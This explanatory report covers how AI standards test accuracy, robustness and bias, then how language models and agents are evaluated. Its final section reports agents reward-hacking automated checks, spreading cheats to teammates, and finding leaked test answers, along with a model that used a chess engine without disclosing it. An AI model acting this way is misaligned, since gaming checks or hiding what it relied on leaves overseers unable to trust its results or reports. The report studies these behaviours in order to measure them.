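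This could be impractical for medical scans. Labelling 30,000 scans would take the three radiologists in the earlier example 7,500 hours, and their labels would have to be almost perfect. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, a flawless system would appear to fail about 30 times.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation. ISO mentions a new model with 97.8% accuracy against an earlier best of 96.2%. On 1,000 test cases, that would be 22 errors against 38. The McNemar test, one of the methods in TS 4213, uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models have no errors in common, there are 60 such cases, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 38 about 5% of the time. If they share 15 errors, the split is 7 to 23, which chance would produce only about 0.5% of the time, so the same accuracy figures give stronger evidence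 of a difference between the models.

A company that compares models many times will eventually find a difference that is due to luck. With 20 independent comparisons of equally good models, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The specification includes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons. The correction works only if the company counts every comparison it made.

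### Functional trustworthiness

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Bernhard Nessler, Sepp Hochreiter and Thomas Doms argued that European law should make statistical testing the mandatory core of any conformity assessment for AI. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers in Austria, and Doms works for TÜV Austria, a testing company that sells AI certificates based on similar ideas.

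1. **A definition of where the system will be used, precise enough to sample from.** Nobody can write a formula for the probability of every possible X-ray. The developer should instead describe in words how someone could collect one random case at a time, including the type of machine, how staff position the patients and who the patients are. Independent engineers should all understand the description in the same way.
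2. **Minimum performance requirements based on risk.** Someone chooses the metrics and the lowest acceptable values by working out what harm each kind of error could do. In ordinary risk management, an engineer estimates how likely a fault is. Here, the engineer decides how likely it may be, and the model has to meet that target.
3. **A test on independent random cases.** No information about the test cases may reach the training process, even through the memory of an engineer who has seen them.

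Nessler and colleagues compare an AI system to a knife whose maker trained it on apples, broccoli and melons. The knife might fail on one variety of apple and on bent cucumbers, and nobody could discover this by studying the training examples. A useful test would measure how often the knife fails when someone prepares a meal in a private kitchen in Europe. The failure rate would probably be different in a commercial kitchen.

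They criticised the draft AI Act, as it stood in 2023, for requiring extensive documentation without setting a testable level of quality. The draft required an "intended purpose", which they considered too vague to sample from, and "sufficiently representative" test data, but didn't mention random sampling. They also objected to rules about training data, because even a model trained on perfectly representative data may be unfair or inaccurate, and only testing the finished model can show whether it is.

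Nessler and colleagues oppose fixed test sets for certification because, when passing is worth money, details of the set will eventually leak into training. A laboratory can address this objection and still follow the rule in TS 4213 that testers use the same data for every model they compare. To do so, it draws a new sample after the developers have finished, tests all the models on it and then retires it. But each round then needs new cases and labels.

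The proposal would supply most of what a test standard needs, and its logic is hard to fault for a system with a stable, well-defined job. Its weakness is the assumption that future use will resemble the test sample. Suppose a pedestrian detector misclassifies 1% of images by day and 10% at night. In a town where 20% of its use is at night, a valid test will find an error rate of about 2.8%. In a city where half its use is at night, the same detector will have an error rate of 5.5%. A certificate based on the town's test would therefore understate the error rate in the city, even though neither the detector nor the test is faulty.

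Reporting the day and night rates separately would solve that problem, because a buyer could calculate the rate for any mixture of the two. It would not help with conditions that nobody thought to separate, such as a new type of street lamp. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts are an unsolved problem for certification. They also limit the method mainly to "locked" systems, which don't change after the test. If the maker updates the model, only a new test can measure the effect.

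Testers also learn little about deliberate attacks from random sampling, because attackers look for inputs that a random sample would almost never include. The same problem arises with chatbots. A tester can measure the answers to a sample of typical first questions, but users can rephrase a question until they get the answer they want.

A more practical objection is that large samples are expensive. A tester can reduce the cost by collecting extra cases from rare but important situations and then weighting the results to match actual use. If night driving makes up 2% of use, a random sample of 1,000 images contains only about 20 taken at night. A tester could instead use 500 day images and 500 night images, and weight the two error rates 98 to 2. This estimates the night-time error rate much more precisely, but the overall rate less precisely if most errors occur by day. Nessler and colleagues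 accept such adjustments if there is a strong mathematical argument for them in each case.

### Three kinds of evidence for robustness

Part 1 of the 24029 series (ISO, 2021) divides methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on many cases and give a level of confidence. Formal methods prove a mathematical property for every input in a defined set. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. Testers often combine these methods. The report also describes a general workflow, from stating a robustness goal to deciding whether the system has met it. It describes robustness as an open area of research.

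Formal methods offer the strongest kind of evidence. Part 2 of the series explains how to use them and is the only part so far to become an International Standard. SC 42 prepared it with the European committee JTC 21. ISO (2023) describes three steps: expressing the network as a mathematical model, stating the requirement mathematically, and running a tool that tries to prove the requirement holds. The tool produces a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or an inconclusive result.

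The requirement is usually local robustness. This means that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a chosen distance, written ε (epsilon), of a particular example. For an example *x* and a classifier *f*:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in which no input number differs from *x* by more than ε

A small 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Testing every combination of just the highest and lowest permitted values would take 2³⁰⁷² tests, a number with 925 digits. That is too many to run, but a proof can cover all the combinations.

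The proof applies only to images close to that one photograph. Global robustness would cover all possible inputs, but it is harder to specify. For example, nobody can easily state which combinations of pixels are valid street scenes. ISO suggests that global robustness suits systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a physical meaning and engineers can state which values are valid.

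### Working out a bound by hand

A simple network might take two inputs, *a* and *b*, output 2*a* − *b*, and raise an alarm if the output is above 1. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the output is 1.5, so the alarm sounds. Does it still sound if each input changes by up to ε?

The output is lowest when *a* is as small as possible and *b* is as large as possible:

2(1 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 1.5 − 3ε

If ε is 0.1, the output is at least 1.2, and the alarm always sounds. This calculation covers every change within the limit. If ε is 0.2, the network fails because the output can fall to 0.9, as in the counterexample *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.7. The network is robust for any ε below one-sixth, or about 0.167.

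Real networks have many layers, and a bound worked out layer by layer can be too pessimistic. Suppose a network first calculates *c* = *a* + *b* and *d* = *a* − *b*, and then adds *c* and *d*. The output has to stay above 1.3, the inputs are again 1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.2. The lowest possible values of *c* and *d* are 1.1 and 0.1, so the method shows only that the output is at least 1.2, which doesn't prove that the network is robust. But *c* reaches its minimum only when *b* is 0.3, and *d* reaches its minimum only when *b* is 0.7, and *b* can't have both values at once. The network is in fact robust, because the output equals 2*a*, which never falls below 1.6.

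A verification tool can do better by splitting the problem into two cases. If *b* is between 0.3 and 0.5, *c* is at least 1.1 and *d* is at least 0.3. If *b* is between 0.5 and 0.7, *c* is at least 1.3 and *d* is at least 0.1. The output is at least 1.4 in both cases, which completes the proof.

Splitting takes time because a tool may have to consider two cases for every neuron whose input could be either negative or positive. Neurons of a common type output zero in place of any negative number, so the two cases have to be handled differently. With 20 such neurons, there are up to 1,048,576 combinations, and large networks can have many thousands of these neurons.

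### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, or sets of related problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

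| 2026 benchmark | Adjustable numbers (parameters) in the network | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers, a newer type of image model | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

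VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition. The tools had six hours for its 18 problems, or 20 minutes each on average. The list gives the sizes of the networks that the tools attempted, whether or not any tool completed a proof. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard the problem is, since the image generators have millions of parameters but only five inputs that can vary.

For larger networks, one of the competing tools switches to statistical sampling, which scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in this competition. It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence, because changing one word can leave the meaning intact or reverse it.

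The competition's organisers have had to settle several questions that would also arise in writing a detailed standard for formal verification. They require common file formats for networks and for the properties to prove. The earlier format for properties had no well-defined grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different versions of it, and a new format came into use in 2026. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, because a false proof is worse than no proof. Verification tools often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it. The organisers now check each counterexample with one fixed version of the software.

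The tools are also changing quickly. The runner-up in 2026 was *vibecheck*, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A standard that required a particular tool would soon be out of date, so it would be better to specify the file format, the time limit and how to check the answers.

A committee would also have to decide how to count inconclusive results. Suppose a classifier is right about 970 of 1,000 images, and a tool proves robustness for 700 of those, finds counterexamples for 150 and runs out of time on 120. The classifier is then both correct and robust on between 70% and 82% of the images. Counting only the proofs is cautious, but it lets the maker raise the score by buying a faster computer without improving the classifier.

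### Statistical tests of robustness

Part 3 of the series is for cases where proof is impossible or covers too little. In the December 2025 draft, ISO (2025) set out several measurements, three of which lead to a pass or fail result.

| Measurement | Example | Result to compare with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in performance | Accuracy on clear recordings and on noisy ones | Difference between the two |
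| Response to a specific change | Swapping neighbouring letters in a sentence | Share of cases in which the answer changes |
| Probability of a violation | Simulating many disturbances, including rare ones | Estimated probability that the network breaks the requirement |

Two further methods are only for comparing networks with one another. One is based on how well a network separates its data, and the other on how simple the shape of its outputs is.

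The draft distinguishes unusual inputs within a system's intended use from inputs outside it. For a system meant to recognise German as spoken in Germany, speech recorded with a poor microphone is within the intended use and Austrian German is outside it. Testing the system on Austrian German doesn't mean that the maker recommends it for Austria, but an Austrian buyer can use the result to judge what to expect.

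Several of the draft's requirements would stop a maker from testing only the easy cases. The maker has to examine each disturbance separately where possible and then test meaningful combinations, such as rain at night. After release, the maker has to collect new data regularly and test against the same thresholds, more often when the risk is higher. The draft also recommends checking the effect of moving a network to different hardware. This check matters for formal proofs too, because a proof about the original network doesn't automatically cover a version with coarser rounding on a car's chip.

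The decision rule is less rigorous because it ignores sampling error. A system counts as robust if the measured drop in accuracy is below the threshold. Suppose accuracy is 95% on 1,000 clear recordings and 91% on 1,000 different, noisy ones. The measured drop is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.2. The system would pass with a threshold of 5 points, though the true drop could well be larger than that.

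The Greek standards body, ELOT (2026), took public comments on the draft until 27 March 2026, and ISO reports that the international vote has also closed.

### Who chooses epsilon and the threshold?

Part 2 explains how to prove robustness within a chosen range, and the draft of part 3 explains how to compare a result with a chosen threshold. Neither gives a single number for every product. The draft requires the maker to set the threshold before the test, based on the task, the conditions of use, and existing knowledge and good practice.

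A good value for ε depends on what the inputs are. If *a* in the alarm example is a temperature reading and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1, passing the test with an ε of 0.1 means sensor error alone can't silence the alarm. A cheaper sensor with an error of 0.2 would need a larger ε, and the same network would fail the test. The calculation is the same for both sensors, so a committee can standardise it without knowing which one the maker will buy.

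A larger ε isn't always better. If the temperature really falls by 0.2, stopping the alarm may be correct. If ε is too large, the system would have to ignore real information, and a lending model could have to give the same decision to applicants with very different incomes. Someone who knows the application has to decide how large a change can be and still count as noise.

Choosing how to measure the distance between images is difficult. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly alters what a person sees, but it can change many pixel values greatly. A proof that covers small changes in every pixel may therefore not cover this shift. ISO's example of a local property for images is a rotation of up to 5 degrees, which is easier to relate to a tilted camera than a limit on pixel values is.

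The threshold depends on the consequences of failure. Getting 2% of slightly blurred pictures wrong is a nuisance in a photo album but could be fatal in a pedestrian detector.

All this is a good reason to keep numerical thresholds out of a general standard, but not to let each maker choose its own. Under the draft of part 3, a maker that hasn't set a threshold at the outset can set one during development, after looking at the system's baseline performance. It has to justify the choice in writing, but can still pick a threshold it already expects to meet.

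A committee for one type of product could do better. Experts on chest X-rays could measure how much images of the same patient vary between machines, use that variation to decide how to alter the test images, and agree on the largest acceptable loss of recall. They would need data from many hospitals and would have to judge how many missed diagnoses are tolerable. They could use the same statistical and formal methods as for any other product.

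## Testing for bias

Engineers mostly agree on how to calculate accuracy, so arguments over accuracy tests tend to be about which metric suits the job and what score is good enough. Fairness appears in nearly every set of AI guidelines, but it is harder to test. Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a system is fair, because they want different things to be equal.

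Testers usually look for unfairness by comparing a system's results across groups, such as women and men. For software that accepts or rejects job applicants, the tester makes a confusion matrix for each group, with counts of true positives (TP, qualified applicants accepted), false positives (FP, unqualified applicants accepted), false negatives (FN, qualified applicants rejected) and true negatives (TN, unqualified applicants rejected). Three common fairness criteria use these counts in different ways.

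| Criterion | What must be the same in every group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all applicants accepted | (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| Equal error rates | Share of qualified applicants rejected, and share of unqualified applicants accepted | FN ÷ (TP + FN), and FP ÷ (FP + TN) |
| Equal predictive value | Precision (share of accepted applicants who are qualified) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) |

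### One classifier, three criteria

Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the classifier accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 450 | 720 |
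| **Selection rate** | 45% | 24% |
| **Qualified applicants rejected** | 20% | 20% |
| **Unqualified applicants accepted** | 10% | 10% |
| **Accepted applicants who are qualified** | 89% | 67% |

The error rates are equal, so a qualified applicant has the same chance of being accepted in either group. But group B gets only 240 of the 690 places, although it supplied half the applicants. A third of the people accepted from group B are also unqualified, compared with a ninth of those from group A, so an employer may come to distrust group B's candidates.

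The developer could try to meet one of the other criteria by changing how the classifier treats group B. The table shows what would happen if group A's results stayed the same.

| Aim for group B | Accepted | Selection rate | Unqualified applicants accepted | Accepted applicants who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as group A | 240 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Same predictive value as group A | 180 | 18% | 2.5% | 89% |
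| Same selection rate as group A | 450 | 45% | At least 31% | At most 44% |

The middle row assumes that the classifier still finds 160 of the qualified applicants, so it can accept only 20 unqualified ones. This equalises the predictive value but widens the gap in selection rates from 21 percentage points to 27. In the last row, the classifier has to accept 450 people from a group with only 200 qualified members, so at least 250 of those accepted are unqualified.

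### The impossibility results

Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that holds for any classifier and any group:

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. FPR is the share of unqualified people accepted, FNR is the share of qualified people rejected, and PPV is the predictive value.

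The equation comes from two expressions for the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those accepted. By the definition of predictive value, the ratio is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. It is also [FPR × (1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − FNR) × *p*]. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the equation.

If both groups had the same PPV and FNR, only the term *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) would differ between them. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the FPR would have to be four times as high in group A. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a classifier with the same PPV in both groups can't also have the same FPR and FNR in both. One exception is a classifier that never accepts an unqualified person, which has an FPR of zero and a PPV of 100% in every group, whatever the base rates.

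Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a simpler reason. With the error rates in the example, a group's selection rate is 0.1 + 0.7*p*, where *p* is the share of the group that is qualified. Both groups would have the same selection rate only if they had the same share of qualified people, or if the classifier accepted qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

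Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
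- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the system predicts perfectly. For example, if qualified people average a score of 0.8 and unqualified people average 0.2 in both groups, group A's overall average is 0.5, which matches its share of qualified people, as calibration requires. Group B's is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, but only 20% of its members are qualified, so the scores overrate them. The only pair of averages that works for both groups is 1 for qualified people and 0 for everyone else. The theorem applies to scores produced by any method, including human judgement.

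Allowing small differences between groups helps only a little. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. In practice, a tolerance can still allow some difference in base rates. If 400 people in group B were qualified instead of 200, the same classifier would have a predictive value of 84% for group B and 89% for group A, which a tolerance of 5 points would allow. A committee could therefore write one standard with tolerances for both error rates and predictive value, but the same software could then pass with one set of applicants and fail with another.

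### Both sides of the COMPAS dispute were right

COMPAS is an American tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

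Chouldechova confirmed both findings using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants. Predictive value was about equal for black and white defendants at every high-risk cut-off from 4 upwards on the ten-point scale, but error rates were unequal across the range. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, equal predictive value made unequal error rates unavoidable.

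The dispute was about which criterion mattered, and the data couldn't settle that. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and argues that the right criterion depends on the use. Equal selection rates may suit hiring or university admissions, where the law sometimes requires them, but are hard to justify for predicting crime. This is a good reason for a general standard not to prescribe one metric for every use.

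### Who counts as qualified?

Error rates and predictive value also depend on the labels. If managers used to overlook good candidates from group B, a company's records will label some qualified people as unqualified. Suppose 300 people in group B are qualified but the records show only 200, and the classifier accepts the 100 mislabelled people at the same 10% rate as others labelled unqualified. It then accepts 170 of the 300, or 57%. The measured rate would still be 80%, the same as for group A, so the classifier would pass the test.

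Labels are often missing for the people a system rejects. For example, an employer doesn't find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The data for tools that predict reoffending usually records new arrests rather than new crimes, so if the police watch one group more closely, its members will appear to reoffend more often.

Selection rates avoid these problems because a tester needs to know only who applied, which group they belong to and whom the system accepted. But a company can equalise selection rates by choosing people from one group at random.

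### What the two ISO/IEC documents do

According to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), SC 42's report on bias, TR 24027, defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Bias in this sense can be harmless or even the purpose of the system. A lending model, for example, is supposed to treat people who repay their debts differently from people who don't. SC 42 therefore writes about "unwanted" bias, so someone has to decide which differences in treatment are unwanted.

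ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) sorts the sources of bias into three groups: human habits of thought, such as favouring one's own group; flaws in the data, such as unrepresentative samples; and engineering decisions, such as the choice of algorithm. Smith, who helps write these standards, counts 23 types of bias in the report. The report's assessment chapter names four fairness metrics.

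| Metric in TR 24027 | What must be equal | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | Pass |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified people accepted | Pass |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified people accepted | Pass |
| Demographic parity | Selection rates | Fail |

Equal predictive value, which Northpointe relied on, has no heading of its own in that chapter, although there is a clause on other metrics. Gornet and Maxwell point out in *Normes techniques et éthique de l'IA* that the report doesn't take a position on which metric is best. Because it is a Technical Report, it also couldn't impose a metric or a threshold.

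TS 12791, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), is a Technical Specification and so can contain requirements. It covers a system from the first plans to disposal. The developer identifies the people the system could affect, considers where the data comes from and sets acceptance criteria. Later steps include testing the data and the running system, and monitoring for changes in the system's surroundings. The specification also covers techniques for reducing bias, some of which change the data and others the training. One familiar data technique gives more weight to records from a group with few examples. Such techniques can reduce the errors a system makes about a group, but the impossibility results still apply.

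TS 12791 doesn't appear to choose a metric or a threshold either. Davis and Schmidt (2025) write in *Standardised bias?* that the specification avoids the disagreement about what bias is and how to treat it. The clause on acceptance criteria is in the planning stage, alongside clauses on stakeholders' needs and risk management, which suggests that each organisation sets its own criteria. The specification also covers only systems that sort items into classes or predict numbers, which excludes chatbots.

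SC 42 has started a narrower project on bias in healthcare, TS 26312, which ISO listed as being at an early stage in June 2026. Limiting a standard to one sector should make it easier to agree on a metric. For example, a hospital screening for a disease will probably care most about whether the system misses more sick people in one group than in another.

Face recognition may be the easiest case. NIST has measured how much the error rates of dozens of algorithms differ between demographic groups. In 2023, Gornet and Maxwell listed a draft ISO/IEC standard from the biometrics committee, SC 37, for quantifying such differences. Testers usually know whether two photographs show the same person. They can also make base rates equal by using the same proportion of matching pairs for every group, so that equal error rates also give equal predictive value. These measurements don't determine how large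 a gap is acceptable, or whether the police should use the software.

### The four-fifths guideline

US employment regulators have used a numerical threshold for unequal hiring since 1978. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact:

selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group < 0.8

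In the example, the ratio is 24 ÷ 45, or 53%, which is well below the limit even though the classifier has equal error rates. If group A's rate stayed at 45%, the employer would have to accept 360 people from group B to reach 80%, and at least 160 of them would be unqualified.

The guideline uses one criterion, selection rates, and sets a limit on the ratio between them. The limit is a rule of thumb and can produce odd results. Selection rates of 5% and 3% differ by only 2 percentage points, but their ratio is 60%, which is below the limit. Rates of 90% and 75% have a ratio of 83%, which is above it, although people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

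The agencies can treat a smaller difference as evidence if it is statistically and practically significant, and they can disregard a larger one if it rests on very few people. An employer whose ratio falls below four-fifths can still defend its selection procedure by showing that the procedure is related to the job. Regulators therefore use the four-fifths figure to decide when to look more closely, and it doesn't decide the case by itself.

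The guideline now has weaker federal backing. It helps enforce the law on disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing that law. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue over disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. The threshold's importance changed with the government while the formula for the ratio stayed the same, which is a practical reason to keep such thresholds out of a technical standard.

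### Who should choose the metric?

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for possible bias and take steps to prevent and reduce it, but doesn't name a fairness metric. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the detail, including procedures for detecting bias and proxy discrimination, in which an apparently neutral fact such as a postcode stands in for a characteristic such as ethnicity.

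Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act thereby leaves hard questions about values to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. The experts arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions themselves, and if they seek consensus among people with opposing interests, they may never find it. Davis and Schmidt also expect difficulty in deciding how detailed a standard should be, since a vague one would not help providers and a prescriptive one could not suit every kind of AI system.

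The opposing view is that a standard can require a provider to choose a metric, justify the choice and report the result, without making the choice itself. The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, takes this approach, according to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. Under the draft, a provider:

1. identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, age and disability;
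2. chooses a metric for each risk and justifies it;
3. fixes the permitted error before testing;
4. tests both the data and the system's output;
5. records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

According to the draft, no system can do best on every metric at once. JTC 21 has taken a similar approach to risk in general. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a draft standard that requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the acceptable levels.

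If Napolitano's account is right, the standards bodies have left the provider to make the choice that Davis and Schmidt doubted the bodies had the authority to make. The bodies have still made smaller decisions that affect who gets protection. For instance, they only recommend testing real-world outcomes. If software recommends equal shares of two groups but recruiters mostly ignore its recommendations for one of them, the compulsory tests could miss the problem.

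The scope contains another such decision. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the standard covers bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) do not want, "according to their specification of the AI system". A case about Facebook's job adverts shows why this wording could matter. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed French adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the adverts didn't target either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found discrimination. If a specification requires the system to show each advert to the people most likely to click on it, the provider could argue that this imbalance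 doesn't count as unwanted bias. Discrimination law would still apply, but the bias test might not flag the imbalance.

Letting the provider choose the metric has its own weakness. Two companies could sell the same classifier from the example, one choosing equal error rates and the other equal selection rates. With a tolerance of 5 points, the first company's product would pass and the second's would fail, although the products are identical. As with robustness thresholds, a company that has already run its own tests can pick a metric on which it expects to do well, even if it has to set the tolerance before the official test. Gornet and Maxwell warned of this in 2023 and thought that prescribing a single metric, or a short list, could make it worse.

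Having to justify the choice should discourage this, but only if someone independent reads the justification. Napolitano points out that the bias profile goes to the authorities, not to the people the system evaluates, and that most providers of high-risk systems for employment, credit, education and welfare can assess their own products. A rejected applicant would not learn which metric the provider used or how large a gap it accepted.

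A standard could solve part of this problem by requiring every provider to report all four counts for each group, or eight numbers in the example, whichever metric it chooses. Readers could then calculate the selection rates, error rates and predictive values and see which criteria the classifier fails. Two laboratories would still need the same rules for choosing and labelling applicants, and results for small groups would need a margin of error. But a committee could agree on such a report without first agreeing on what is fair, and a law or a regulator could add a threshold for a particular use. The report would be less useful without reliable labels, because only the selection rates could then be trusted.

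### The state of the European standard

JTC 21 reviewed the bias draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. It also reviewed prEN 18284, which covers the quality of datasets and includes ways to measure how representative they are. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the committee hoped to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. The bias draft opened for public comment in October, and DIN's edition is dated November.

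The draft can still change, and following it does not yet give a presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), has called for more openness about how such standards are developed. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have introduced an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. If JTC 21 uses this measure for the bias standard, comments from the enquiry, including any on who should see the bias profile, will not be addressed until the next version.

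## Testing language models and agents

SC 42's documents on accuracy, robustness and bias deal mostly with software that sorts items into classes or predicts numbers. A language model writes free text instead. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files and running programs. Developers and government institutes already test both with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), red teaming, and language models used as graders.

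### Why chatbots and agents are harder to test

Testers can check a scan classifier's answer by comparing it with a label. A chatbot can word a correct reply about a refund in thousands of ways, and a wrong reply may differ from a correct one by a single "not". Testers therefore write a rubric that describes what an answer must contain to earn each score, and someone has to apply it to every answer. Deciding whether an output is correct, known as the oracle problem, thus takes more work for a chatbot than for a scan classifier.

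An agent's behaviour also depends on what it has already seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automatic check, and some cheated to pass it, which AI researchers call reward hacking. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A laboratory that gives every agent an empty record could therefore report a much lower cheating rate than one that lets agents share their work, for the same model.

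Test questions can also leak. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so the training data may include a published benchmark and its answers. An agent may also find the answers during the test, which NIST calls solution contamination. NIST found cases of this in records of past evaluations. Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk. In July 2026, NIST started a programme called AITE that tests models on data they can't have seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

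Models also change quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, lists five models from Google and OpenAI with dates between 10 and 18 November. Two of them are dated six days apart: Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0%. Balloting an international standard takes months, so a standard for language models will last longer if it describes a method rather than naming particular models or questions.

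### Benchmarks

A benchmark test has four steps:

1. The tester chooses the questions or tasks and decides how to score the answers.
2. The tester fixes the prompt (the instructions that go with each question), the tools the model may use, and settings such as how long it may reason.
3. The model answers every question, usually several times because its answers vary.
4. The tester scores the answers and combines the scores into one figure with a margin of error.

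The way a tester combines repeated attempts into a score can by itself change the result greatly. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set, and the tester gives it five attempts at each. Its score is 30% if the tester averages the attempts, 83% if one success in five is enough, and 16% if at least three attempts must succeed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions all three approaches and recommends that testers state which one they used.

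The network consists of nine countries and the EU. Its guide lists most of what a standard would have to specify or require testers to report, including the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring rules, the model's version and the company that hosts it. The host matters because two companies can run the same model differently. For example, one may round the model's internal numbers more coarsely to save money. Answers can also vary even when the tester sets randomness to zero.

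A committee would also have to decide whether every model should get the same prompt. Using one prompt makes the comparison simple, but a prompt that suits one model may lower another's score. To measure each model's best performance, the network recommends adjusting the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the final score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the score. A benchmark of 500 questions would then leave 100 to 150 for the score. If a model gets 80% of 100 questions right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for all 500.

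NIST has proposed statistical models that can account for some questions being harder than others. It tried them on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Statistical methods cannot correct for an ambiguous prompt. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played against a strong chess program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs, won 19 games, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the prompt as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In five runs with this definition, the model never used the engine and lost every game.

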